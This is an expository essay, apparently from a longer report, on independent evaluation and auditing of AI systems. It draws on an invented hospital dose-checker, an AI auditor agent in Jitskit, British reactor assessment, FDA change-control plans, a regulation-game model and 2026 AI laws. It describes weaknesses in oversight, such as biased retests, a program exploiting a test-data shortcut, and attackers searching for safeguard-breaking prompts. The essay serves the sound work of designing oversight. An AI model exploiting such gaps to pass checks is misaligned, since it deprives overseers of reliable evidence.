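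| Task and measure | Model | Original | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in lymph nodes, balanced accuracy | ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| | Vision Transformer | 73.8% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Chest X-rays, AUROC | ResNet-50 | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| | Vision Transformer | 0.718 | 0.770 | 0.773 |
| Skin lesions, AUROC | ResNet-50 | 0.787 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| | Vision Transformer | 0.801 | 0.685 | 0.802 |

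ModelAuditor's advice helped most with lymph nodes. On chest X-rays it was barely better than AutoAugment, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. On skin lesions, the advice improved all four models, though the Vision Transformer only slightly, while AutoAugment made three of them worse.

The paper's summary reports a recovery of 15–25% of the performance lost at new sites, which is hard to reconcile with its tables. ResNet-50 scored 98.9% on lymph-node images from familiar hospitals and 87.1% on images from the new one, and retraining recovered about 70% of that gap.

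Kuhn and Buettner also had a copy of ModelAuditor, with no information from the first audit, examine the retrained Vision Transformer for lymph nodes. It reported that the model could now perform consistently across different scanning equipment. The model had improved a lot, but its balanced accuracy was still about 10 percentage points lower at the new hospital than at familiar ones. A hospital that read only the second audit could easily have been too confident in the model.

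A fresh copy has no memory of its earlier advice, but it chooses from the same list of image changes. A model trained on those changes should do well when the tool simulates them again. The images from the new hospital were a better test because they came from neither the training data nor the tool. Any evaluator that recommends a correction has a similar problem at the retest, since a failure would also reflect badly on its advice. The safety body could ask a second group of pharmacists to choose the retest cases.

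### When a failure reveals a missing requirement

Some failures don't break any written requirement. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), Liu, Krentsel and colleagues describe many of these in Jitskit, a set of AI agents that write database software to a specification. One specification set a memory budget of 8 GB. The first workable program used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test. The person who wrote the specification had assumed any sensible program would leave some memory free. After the researchers made this a requirement, the agents produced a program that left about 15% free.

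Jitskit includes an auditor, an AI agent that periodically reads the program and compares it with the specification. When the auditor finds a gap, it writes a test that every later version must pass. A person can review these tests before the team keeps them for future projects.

That review matters because a suspicious shortcut is sometimes legitimate. One program became much faster because the test data used consecutive whole numbers as labels, which let it skip a normal lookup step. With most other kinds of label, it would have returned wrong answers. The researchers propose scrambling the labels in the test. But they say that if real users' labels are also consecutive numbers, the specification should state this and allow the shortcut. An evaluator who finds a gap should likewise ask whether to add a requirement or state more clearly where the system may operate.

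A company under outside evaluation may object that the requirements have changed, and sometimes it will be right. The Jitskit team didn't face this objection because it controlled both the specification and the software. Suppose a patient already takes the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and a clinician adds a combined painkiller that also contains it. Each order looks safe on its own, and the hypothetical model examines orders one at a time. It gives the second order a score of 0.20, which doesn't trigger an alarm.

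The safety body should first check whether the existing requirements cover this. They partly do. Pharmacists would call the second order dangerous, so it counts as a miss under the 2% limit, and the company has no grounds to object. But if such orders are rare enough, the model could miss every one and stay within the limit. If the pharmacists want the model to catch them all, they need a new requirement that the score be at least 0.70 whenever an order takes a patient's total daily dose of any ingredient above the maximum.

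The new rule should go through the same steps as the original ones, and pharmacists who have not seen the model's results should set its limit. They also need to check whether it conflicts with the other rules. For example, if clinicians often write overlapping painkiller orders as alternatives, and nurses give only one of them, the new rule could push false alarms above 5%. The pharmacists would then have to write an exception for alternatives.

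To be fair to the company, the safety body should number each edition of the requirements and leave earlier verdicts unchanged. It could report that version 3 of the model met edition 1 and has an open finding under edition 2. Hospitals would then learn of the danger without being led to think that the company failed a test it had never agreed to. The company should get a chance to comment and a reasonable date for compliance, though a serious danger may justify warning hospitals immediately. If the safety body evaluates rival products, it should apply the same rule to them from the same date.

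The safety body then needs new cases to test the requirement, because the company already knows about the paracetamol order that exposed the gap. That order can still go into the regression suite. As with the separate tests for patient groups, each added test gives a good model another chance to fail by bad luck, so the safety body may need larger samples. It should also be willing to drop a requirement when the hazard has gone, for example if the hospital's ordering system starts to block duplicate ingredients before they reach the model.

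## Tracking findings until they are closed

After a few rounds, the invented safety body may have thirty open findings, some about versions of the model that no hospital still runs. If it tracks them by email, a fault can be forgotten because each side thinks the other is dealing with it. A written record for each finding prevents this. The record also sets in advance the evidence needed to close the finding, which makes it harder to weaken the standard in the last week before a release.

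### One finding from start to finish

This is a complete record for the morphine fault, with invented dates and results. The hospital is already using the model on a trial basis.

| Finding 14 | |
|---|---|
| Requirement broken | Dose rule, edition 1: for a listed drug, a higher dose never gets a lower score |
| Evidence | Morphine, same patient: 10 mg scores 0.62 and 20 mg scores 0.55. The search found 39 similar pairs, and the company has 20 of the 40 |
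| Severity | Serious |
| System version | 3.0, alarm threshold 0.70 |
| Responsible person | The company's chief engineer, by name |
| Deadline | 16 March. Until closure, a pharmacist checks every opioid order by hand |
| Proposed correction | The company will retrain the model on more high-dose opioid orders |
| Evidence needed for closure | All 40 pairs pass, 100,000 new queries reveal no breach, and the model still meets the miss limit for adults |
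| Who signs | The lead evaluator, and a pharmacist who did not help to find the fault |
| 2 February | Opened |
| 12 March | Closed on version 3.1, which met all three conditions |
| 2 April | Reopened. Version 3.1 misses 31 of 1,000 dangerous orders for children, and version 3.0 missed 9. The hospital goes back to 3.0 and resumes the manual checks |
| 10 April | New correction and deadline (15 May). The company will keep version 3.0's weights and add code that replaces each score with the highest score at that dose or any lower one. Closure now also requires tests of false alarms and alarm times |
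| 8 May | Closed on version 3.2. An engineer confirms that the code runs on every order. All 40 pairs pass, and new queries reveal no breach. The model flags 120 of 3,000 harmless orders, and the slowest kidney alarm takes 6 minutes |

The safety body made a mistake when it closed the finding in March. It had repeated the miss-limit test only for adults because all the new training orders were for adults. But retraining changes weights that the model uses for every patient. Then a pharmacist on the children's ward reported two antibiotic overdoses that had raised no alarm. The safety body ran version 3.1 on its withheld orders for children and found that the new version missed 24 orders that version 3.0 had caught, 19 of them for antibiotics.

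The children's misses break a different requirement, so they get their own record, finding 19. The safety body also has to reopen finding 14, because the hospital has gone back to version 3.0, which still has the morphine fault. If finding 14 stayed closed, the list would show no breach of the dose rule while the wards were running a model that breaks it.

Version 3.2 needs less retesting than version 3.1 did. The new code can only raise a score, so version 3.2 can't miss an order that version 3.0 caught, and finding 19 can close too. But higher scores could cause more false alarms, and scoring several doses for every order could delay alarms, so the safety body tests for both.

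### Severity grades with consequences

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Great Britain, has a simple way of grading its concerns about a new reactor design. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) defines three grades:

- A Regulatory Query asks for clarification or more information and doesn't necessarily imply a fault.
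- A Regulatory Observation identifies a possible shortfall that the designer must do new work to resolve.
- A Regulatory Issue identifies a serious shortfall that could stop ONR from accepting the design.

ONR can raise a query to a higher grade if the designer doesn't answer it properly, and can put a serious problem straight into the top grade. For observations and issues, the designer must submit a resolution plan that describes the work and how long it will take. ONR publishes the observations and issues along with these plans.

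The designer can see from each grade what to do next, which a score out of ten would not show. The safety body could use "question", "moderate" and "serious" in the same way. It should base the grade on how badly a patient could be hurt and whether staff would catch the error in time, regardless of how hard the fault is to fix.

The company will sometimes want a finding graded as less serious. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without allowing the companies to unduly influence the conclusions. For example, the company could show that a test order gave the wrong body weight, but it would not help decide whether the fault is serious.

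Rarity justifies a lower grade only if nobody is looking for the fault. ONR doesn't use numerical risk estimates for decisions about security, because the threat comes from an intelligent adversary who plans. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot whose safeguards fail on one prompt in a million, because an attacker will search for that prompt and then share it.

### Decisions to make before the first test

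The safety body can't stop a release itself, so the hospital has to attach consequences to the grades. The hospital might agree in writing that no new version goes onto a ward while a serious finding is open, and that a version with an open moderate finding gets only a limited trial. If the company doesn't supply the evidence for a requirement, such as logs for the kidney rule, the hospital should treat that requirement as unmet.

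Sometimes the hospital will want to use the model in spite of a finding. Its medical director is a good choice to accept that risk, because the director is responsible for the patients. British nuclear law similarly makes the company licensed to run a plant ultimately responsible for its safety. The company selling the model shouldn't accept the risk, because it profits from the sale. Nor should the safety body, which would then have a reason to play down any harm.

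Suppose an old laboratory link on one ward makes kidney alarms arrive 12 minutes after the result, two minutes over the limit. That leaves the pharmacist three minutes to stop the next dose instead of five. The director could accept the delay for 60 days if nurses on that ward phone the pharmacist before giving gentamicin. The finding stays open during that time, with the director's reason and the end date in the record.

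A finding should go to senior people on both sides if the company misses a deadline, two corrections fail, or the two sides can't agree on the grade. If patients are in immediate danger, the evaluator should call the medical director the same day. At ONR, a designer who disagrees with a decision can take it to the official who made it, then to that official's managers, and finally to the Chief Nuclear Inspector. After that, the designer can request a formal review, but only of the process ONR used to reach the decision.

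The number of rounds needs a limit too, since each extra try gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. The safety body might allow three corrections per finding, then require the company to propose a different design or withdraw the feature. ONR's process instead limits time. In each step, ONR and the designer agree on a deadline for the designer to submit new information, and ONR reviews whether both sides are ready before the next step begins.

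The evaluator should refuse to give a verdict in some situations, such as when the company keeps changing the model during the test or the withheld orders have leaked. ONR refuses to begin an assessment that it doesn't consider "meaningful". One of its examples is a request to assess only a reactor's control system, because ONR couldn't reach a balanced judgement without the rest of the plant. A refusal should state what would make a verdict possible, and the hospital should treat it like any other missing evidence.

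### Giving advice without designing the correction

Engineers whose model has failed will naturally ask the evaluator how to fix it. Suppose a pharmacist at the safety body had suggested the code in version 3.2, and the retest had found false alarms on 5.3% of harmless orders, just above the 5% limit. The pharmacist would have had to fail a correction they had proposed, and might have been tempted to ask for another sample. The company could also have complained that it had done what it was told. Even a scrupulous evaluator is likely to test for the problems they thought of while designing the correction and overlook the rest.

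An evaluator who refused to discuss corrections would waste what they know. Mökander describes the same tension in financial auditing, where auditors must be independent but audits work best when both sides cooperate. Since the 1980s, clients have also expected auditors to advise management. The profession responded with the "three lines of defence" model, which gives managers, internal auditors and external auditors separate roles.

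ONR wants to talk to designers early, while changes are still cheap. But it also wants a design to be mature enough to minimise the risk of ONR "becoming part of the RP's design process" (the RP, or requesting party, is usually the reactor's vendor). To help avoid this, ONR has the designer write the resolution plan. ONR judges whether the plan is detailed enough to work, and the designer can still solve the problem another way.

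The safety body can do the same. It can explain which property failed, give examples and state what evidence would close the finding. It can ask what a proposed correction will do to children's scores, or point out that a proposal can't meet the requirement. If it mentions published methods, it should mention several. It should not write the code, choose the training data or promise a pass. Instead of suggesting the code in version 3.2, it could have said, "Show us that the score can't fall for any patient, including those we haven't tested."

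Sometimes the only person who knows how to fix a fault works for the evaluator. That person can help the company, but somebody else has to choose the retest cases and approve closing the finding. The record should list the advice the evaluator's employee gave so that readers can judge how independent the retest was.

### How Britain assesses a reactor design

ONR's procedure, Generic Design Assessment, lets a designer find out whether a reactor would be acceptable in Britain before anyone starts to build it. It is voluntary, and the designer pays ONR's costs. The 2024 guidance divides it into three steps:

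1. Initiation, about 12 months. The two sides agree on the scope, and the designer identifies gaps in its own evidence.
2. Fundamental assessment, about 12 months. ONR looks for "showstoppers" that could rule out the design.
3. Detailed assessment, about 24 months. ONR examines a sample of the evidence in depth, typically across 22 topics that range from chemistry to human factors.

The designer has to freeze the design on an agreed date, and the safety case must match the frozen design exactly. The designer sorts later changes by their possible effect on safety, and ONR has to agree before a significant late change can enter the assessment.

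After the third step, ONR can confirm that the design is acceptable, decline to do so, or give an interim confirmation. An interim confirmation lists significant but resolvable problems, and ONR gives one only if the designer has a credible plan for resolving each of them. Less serious matters may pass to the company that will run the plant, because they depend on the site, that company's choices or equipment that nobody has built yet. A hospital could receive similar findings about a dose checker, such as a requirement to measure how quickly its own laboratory system sends kidney results.

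Even a full confirmation has no binding legal force and does not give permission to build. ONR's power to stop work comes from the separate site licence, under which it can impose legally binding hold points. For example, a plant's owner can't start construction that matters to nuclear safety until ONR agrees.

Assessments this thorough take years. ONR began assessing four designs in 2007, and the designers withdrew two of them. It finished the other two in 2012 and 2017, the second after a pause of several years. Assessing two later designs took about four and five years.

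The regulators announced changes in May 2026, in ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026). According to ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, they are working towards completing the two steps after initiation in two years. The 2024 guidance allowed about three. The regulators say their safety standards will stay the same and much of the time saved will come from stricter entry conditions, since assessment goes fastest when the design is stable and the documents are complete from the start. They warn that significant changes partway through will still cause delays. A developer that keeps retraining its model during an evaluation should also expect delays.

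### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Makers of learned medical devices often want to update them frequently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, would normally require a new application for each significant change. But a December 2022 law lets it approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

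The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts. If the invented dose checker were under FDA rules, its plan might look like this:

| Part | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain every three months on new orders from the same kinds of patient |
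| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and install each change, with pass marks fixed in advance | Install only if the new version misses at most 12 of 1,000 fresh dangerous orders in each patient group |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | New adult orders could make the model worse for children, so test children separately |

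The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, supporting new scanners, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA will comment on a draft plan before the manufacturer applies, but it doesn't approve plans at that stage.

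The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Suppose a plan allowed the share of dangerous orders that the dose checker misses to rise by up to 0.3 percentage points with each update. The miss rate could go from 1.0% to 2.2% over four updates without breaking that limit, but a comparison with the original would show that it had more than doubled.

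If a new version fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not install the change. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a technician loading the wrong file. This exception is reasonable, but an outside evaluator would want to see the explanation, since a manufacturer that dislikes a result has a reason to blame the test.

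The plan's main weakness as outside oversight is that the manufacturer tests its own updates. The FDA reviews the method in advance, and the manufacturer keeps the results in its own files. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, it will probably need a new application, and the FDA can take legal action.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), it has the same three parts and still requires a new application when a change falls outside the plan. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market. This shows that manufacturers find the plans usable, but not that the updated devices have stayed safe.

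A learned system needs both a fixed design, as in Britain's reactor procedure, and fixed rules for changing it, as in the FDA's plan. It needs the first because the safety body can't test a model that changes every week, and the second because a hospital can't wait for a full evaluation every time the company has new data.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

Much of the paperwork carries over easily to chatbots. An evaluator can grade its findings, ask the developer for resolution plans, publish both, and refuse to test a version that the developer hasn't frozen. It can also pass some findings to the businesses that use the chatbot. For example, a hospital that uses it to write discharge letters would have to check the letters for its own patients.

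The scope of an approval is harder to transfer. ONR says it is not in a position to approve individual components "which may be used in a range of applications", and a general-purpose model is such a component. An evaluator can limit the assessment to a particular product and use, such as discharge letters on adult wards. It can also focus on harms that depend less on the setting, such as helping someone make a weapon.

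The FDA's plans have a similar limit, since they depend on a fixed intended use and a short list of changes. Retraining a chatbot could affect its coding, its medical advice and its willingness to refuse dangerous requests at once, and nobody could write a pass mark for every use. Advance approval is more realistic for narrow changes, such as an update to a filter that blocks one kind of attack. Even then, the evaluator should also test ordinary requests, because a stricter filter may start blocking harmless ones.

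A two-year assessment could also easily outlast a model's time at the frontier. General-purpose models usually have no equivalent of ONR's hold points.

### Which updates need a retest

The safety body and the company can agree on a list like this before the first update:

| Change to the dose checker | Retest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Full | Any score may have changed |
| Alarm threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.75 | Partial: misses, false alarms, kidney rule and alarm cap | The scores are the same, so the dose rule still holds |
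| New laboratory link on one ward | Partial: kidney alarm times on that ward | The link affects only when results arrive |
| First use on a new kind of ward | Partial: all the requirements, but only for that ward's patients | Results for existing patients still apply |
| New logo on the login screen | None, apart from a check that 50 test orders get the same scores as before | The change shouldn't affect the model |

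The company has an incentive to describe every change as minor, so it shouldn't classify changes alone. ONR expects reactor designers to have committees that oversee the classification and a way to alert ONR to the more significant changes. The safety body could ask for a list of every change, including the trivial ones, and fully retest a random few of the trivial ones. If one of these, such as a new logo, turns out to have changed the scores, the safety body should review the company's other classifications.

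### What can reopen a finding

A serious injury after a missed alarm should always reopen the relevant finding, and so should a new counterexample to a rule that contains the word "never". For findings about rates, the safety body needs a threshold for reopening them. If clinicians write 150 dangerous orders every three months and the model misses 1% of them, the hospital should expect one or two misses. The safety body might reopen the miss-limit finding if it sees five in three months.

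A model that still had a 1% miss rate would reach five misses in only about 2% of quarters, so false alarms about the model would be rare. The trigger would catch a rise to 5% in about 87% of quarters, but it would catch a rise to 3%, which is also above the limit, in only about 47%. These figures optimistically assume that staff eventually notice every miss. The hospital therefore can't rely on incident reports alone, and the safety body should also run withheld orders through the live model at set intervals.

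### When an approval expires

ONR's confirmation of a reactor design lasts ten years, to match the interval between safety reviews at existing nuclear plants. ONR may have to reconsider it sooner if the design or the relevant standards change. To renew it, the designer has to review the whole safety case again and may have to make improvements that have become reasonably practicable since the first assessment.

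Ten years is far too long to rely on an audit of a learned system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it, or if people start to use it differently. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind every conclusion, and that a conclusion lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

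They would combine this with checks at different speeds. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture in periodic deep reviews. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated tests would continuously check for changes in the model's settings and in how it answers customers' software. This is a long-term proposal, not an experimental result, so it is still unclear how well the automated tests would work. They would be straightforward for the dose checker. But a chatbot's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the tests would need many answers to detect a small change, and someone would still have to judge whether the change was dangerous.

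The safety body could approve the dose checker for 12 months, with the approval ending sooner if the company retrains the model or the hospital starts using it for a new kind of patient. Switching the model off as soon as the approval ends could be dangerous, because nurses may have come to rely on its alarms. The hospital could keep it running for another 14 days while pharmacists check every order for the riskiest drugs by hand. The hospital needs to have those pharmacists available before the approval ends.

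## What makes a developer comply

An evaluator can describe a fault accurately and still have no way to get it corrected. The invented safety body can rely on the hospital to keep a faulty version off the wards, but most evaluators of AI models can't rely on anyone to keep a faulty model out of use. The developer decides whether a correction is worth making, and its decision depends largely on what happens if it does nothing.

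### The regulation game

*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models a developer's decision whether to comply as a game with three players. The developer trains a model and wants it to be as accurate as possible. A fairness regulator wants the model to treat groups of people alike, and a privacy regulator wants to protect the people whose records are in the training data. These regulators have more power than most outside evaluators, because they set the requirement, measure the model and impose the penalty. The penalty could be a fine, or the sales a company expects to lose when a watchdog publishes a bad report.

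When the regulators move first, the game runs like this:

1. The fairness regulator announces γ, the most unfairness it will tolerate. The privacy regulator announces ε, the privacy budget, which limits how much one person's record can affect the model.
2. The builder trains a model and releases it.
3. The regulators measure the model's actual unfairness, γ̂, and its actual privacy budget, ε̂. Each penalty is proportional to the excess over the limit:
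   - fairness penalty = C_fair × max(0, γ̂ − γ)
   - privacy penalty = C_priv × max(0, ε̂ − ε)
4. The builder adjusts the model, the regulators can adjust C_fair and C_priv, and the next round begins.

A model within both limits incurs no penalty. The builder tries to make this total as small as possible:

builder's loss = error + λ_fair × fairness penalty + λ_priv × privacy penalty

Each λ converts a penalty into units of error. If λ is 0.01, the builder would accept one more percentage point of error to avoid one unit of penalty. A fine that would ruin a small company may barely affect a rich one, and only the builder knows its own λ.

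The game repeats indefinitely, and the players care more about the next few rounds than about later ones. If the builder ignores a limit because the penalty is too low, the regulators can raise the penalty in a later round.

To simulate the game, the researchers first trained many models under different limits. They kept those that no other model beat on one measure without doing worse on another. This set, the Pareto frontier, shows how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in fairness or privacy. Every player could see the frontier, and each in turn took a small step along it in the direction that reduced its own loss. The researchers then trained a model at the new settings and updated the frontier. They proved that this procedure finds an equilibrium in which no player gains by ignoring the shared information, much as a driver has no reason to ignore a traffic light that everyone else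 obeys.

### What the regulators gain by moving first

In the first four games, the regulators announced limits but no penalties. In all four, the builder's models met the limits at first, then drifted until they broke either the fairness limit or the privacy limit.

Another experiment tested whether it matters if the builder or the regulator moves first, using models that classify faces by gender and can decline to answer. When the builder moved first, its models were 5 percentage points more accurate on average and answered 5 percentage points more of the queries than when the regulator moved first. Unfairness rose by only 0.02, but the privacy budget was 4.0 higher on average, which means weaker privacy protection.

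Lowering ε by 4.0 makes the limit on one record's influence about 55 times stricter, because the guarantee depends on e^ε (e^4 ≈ 55). But it doesn't necessarily make the model private. If ε fell from 8 to 4, one record could still make some results about 55 times more likely. The lesson for the invented safety body is to publish its limits before the company trains the model.

Regulators can also find a workable penalty without knowing λ. In one simulation, they set both the fairness penalty (C_fair) and the privacy penalty (C_priv) to 1.0, and many of the games ended with models that broke the fairness limit by 6%. Raising both penalties to 3.0 ended those violations but led to larger breaches of the privacy limit, which stopped when C_priv was raised to 4.5. Penalizing one violation can evidently push a builder into another, so an evaluator should retest all the requirements after a penalty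 changes. Very large penalties can also backfire. In some runs, they raised privacy budgets by an average of 0.25.

### What the game assumes

The biggest assumption is that the regulators and the developer all know which trade-offs are achievable. Yaghini and colleagues argue that they don't need the same data, as long as it comes from the same kind of source. They tested this by giving the regulators one set of face photographs and the developer another. The game followed much the same course for both sides, although the developer's model was 2% more accurate.

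This is reasonable for face classifiers, which a public agency could train for itself, but much less so for frontier models. Few agencies could afford to train a series of them to find out how much a safety limit reduces capability, so they would have to ask the developer, which has an incentive to exaggerate the reduction.

The game also assumes that regulators can measure every violation. The researchers knew the privacy budget of each simulated model because they had chosen the training settings. A real regulator would need to see the training code and records. The simulated builder hides nothing, and its choices depend only on accuracy and penalties.

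The results may not apply to other tasks. The researchers found different trade-offs for different tasks and warn that a recommendation based on classifying age could be ineffective or too strict for classifying gender. The 4.0 figure is good evidence that moving first can matter, but it doesn't predict how much a hospital or an AI regulator would gain by moving first.

### How large a penalty has to be

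Suppose the invented dose checker misses dangerous orders more often for dialysis patients than for everyone else, and the gap exceeds an agreed limit by 0.10. The company can retrain the model to reduce the excess to 0.05, but the model's overall error rate then rises by 0.02. Let k be what each unit of excess costs the company, measured in units of error. In the game's terms, k is λ × C. Retraining pays only if the saving in penalties is at least as large as the added error:

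k × (0.10 − 0.05) ≥ 0.02, so k ≥ 0.4

If k is 0.3, leaving the fault alone costs 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030. Correcting it costs 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.035, so the company leaves the fault and accepts the penalty. If k is 0.5, leaving the fault costs 0.050 and correcting it costs 0.045, so the company retrains.

The safety body can convert this into money if it knows what an error costs the company. For example, if each percentage point of error loses $1 million in sales, the penalty has to be at least $40 million per unit of excess, which is $4 million for an excess of 0.10 and $2 million for 0.05.

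These numbers assume that the company is always caught. If the probability of detection is q, the company expects to pay only that fraction of the penalty, and the requirement becomes k ≥ 0.4 ÷ q:

| Chance of detection | Smallest k that works | Penalty for an excess of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | $4 million |
| 50% | 0.8 | $8 million |
| 25% | 1.6 | $16 million |
| 10% | 4.0 | $40 million |

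Better testing can replace a larger fine. If an evaluator doubles the chance of detecting a violation, the fine can be half as large and still deter the developer.

Small violations are usually harder to detect, which gives the company a reason to correct a violation only partly. Suppose the penalty for a detected violation is k times the excess, and the safety body detects an excess of 0.10 half the time but an excess of 0.05 only a fifth of the time. Cutting the excess from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers the expected penalty from 0.05k to 0.01k. If that cut adds 0.02 to the error rate, it is worthwhile when k is at least 0.5. Removing the remaining 0.05 saves only another 0.01k, so if it also adds 0.02 to the error rate, k has to be at least 2. A company facing a k of 1 would therefore cut the excess to 0.05 and stop there.

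A cap on fines can make the scheme fail. The first correction costs this company $2 million in sales, so a fine capped at $1 million won't persuade it to retrain, even if it is certain to be caught.

### The pressures on developers in December 2026

The table below compares the main sources of pressure. SB 315, SB 813 and AB 1405 are state laws that governors signed in 2026.

| Source | Who sets the requirement | Who checks | Can anyone compel a correction? | From when |
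|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | EU legislators | European Commission, which can appoint independent experts | Yes, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement: 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts wrote it, and developers choose whether to sign | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the Commission | Only through the AI Act | July 2025 |
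| Illinois SB 315 | The state lists the topics, and the developer writes the rules | An auditor hired by the developer | No express power, only fines | 1 January 2028 for the rules and audits |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, for evaluators | A state-designated evaluator, if a developer wants one | No | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The state, for auditors | A state agency checks the auditors | No, but the agency can strike off an auditor | 1 January 2029 |
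| Great American AI Act | Congress, if it passes the bill | Federally licensed auditors | Not in force | No date |
| White House accord | The White House and the companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | No | 29 September 2026 |
| Procurement | The customer | The customer or its chosen evaluator | Yes, if the contract allows it | Date of the contract |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer or its chosen evaluator | Indirectly, through price or refusal of cover | Start of the policy |
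| Lawsuits | Legislatures and courts | The court | Sometimes, by court order | Usually after harm |
| Publicity | Whoever publishes | Researchers, journalists, staff | No | Any time |

### Europe's power to order a correction

The EU has the strongest powers on this list. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can request access to the source code. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale or have the developer withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make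 models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

The code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable when evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers an incentive not to search very hard.

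Specialised systems in sensitive uses have separate rules under the same Act that start later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

### Illinois and the developer's own rules

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work.

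The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 calculations. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The invented dose checker is far outside its scope.

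The Act lists ten topics that a developer's safety framework must cover, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, but the developer chooses the thresholds. The auditor then judges whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements, one of which is to follow its own framework. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary, but can require the auditor to read it on site without taking notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, though it can't make the payment depend on the result.

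The developer has 30 days to publish the report with redactions, and the Act gives the state access only to a redacted version. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the Act doesn't expressly empower anyone to order them. Failing to follow the framework or to have the audit is a violation. Only the state's Attorney General can seek fines, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

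For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's 3% limit would be $15 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit (AAL-2) costs about $1 million or more, so a first fine for skipping an audit may cost no more than the audit itself. Larger fines for repeat violations give developers more reason to comply, as does the embarrassment of being the only large developer without a report.

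SB 315 may do more to raise the chance of detecting violations than the penalty for them. It protects employees with safety responsibilities who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens lives. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law otherwise closely follows California's and New York's definitions and thresholds, so large developers will already be preparing much of the paperwork.

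### California's rules for evaluators

Under the California statute *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), a state agency must develop criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider the organizations' expertise and independence and create a procedure for suspending or removing them. It will also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

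No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. The framework's most direct effect may be in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law doesn't settle the case, but it is relevant evidence, which gives developers some reason to get one.

AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. Members of the public can report misconduct by registered auditors, and the state can remove auditors from the registry. The final version prohibits auditors from negotiating for a job with a client during an audit. An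 earlier version barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The earlier rule was better, because an auditor who hopes to join the client soon after the audit has nearly as much reason to be lenient as one who is already negotiating for a job.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

In July 2026, DLA Piper (2026) described a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act by a bipartisan pair of federal legislators. The draft would require large frontier developers to hire auditors that the federal government licenses and oversees, combining Illinois's duty with California's supervision. A developer could satisfy Illinois's SB 315 by meeting a federal standard, provided the standard requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

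The accord, by contrast, relies on the companies to keep their promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and it calls for internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". It resembles the limits without penalties in the regulation game, and the simulated builders eventually broke every set of those. The comparison is too pessimistic because real companies also worry about their reputations, but the accord still lets a developer decide how to respond to a bad audit.

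### Customers, insurers and courts

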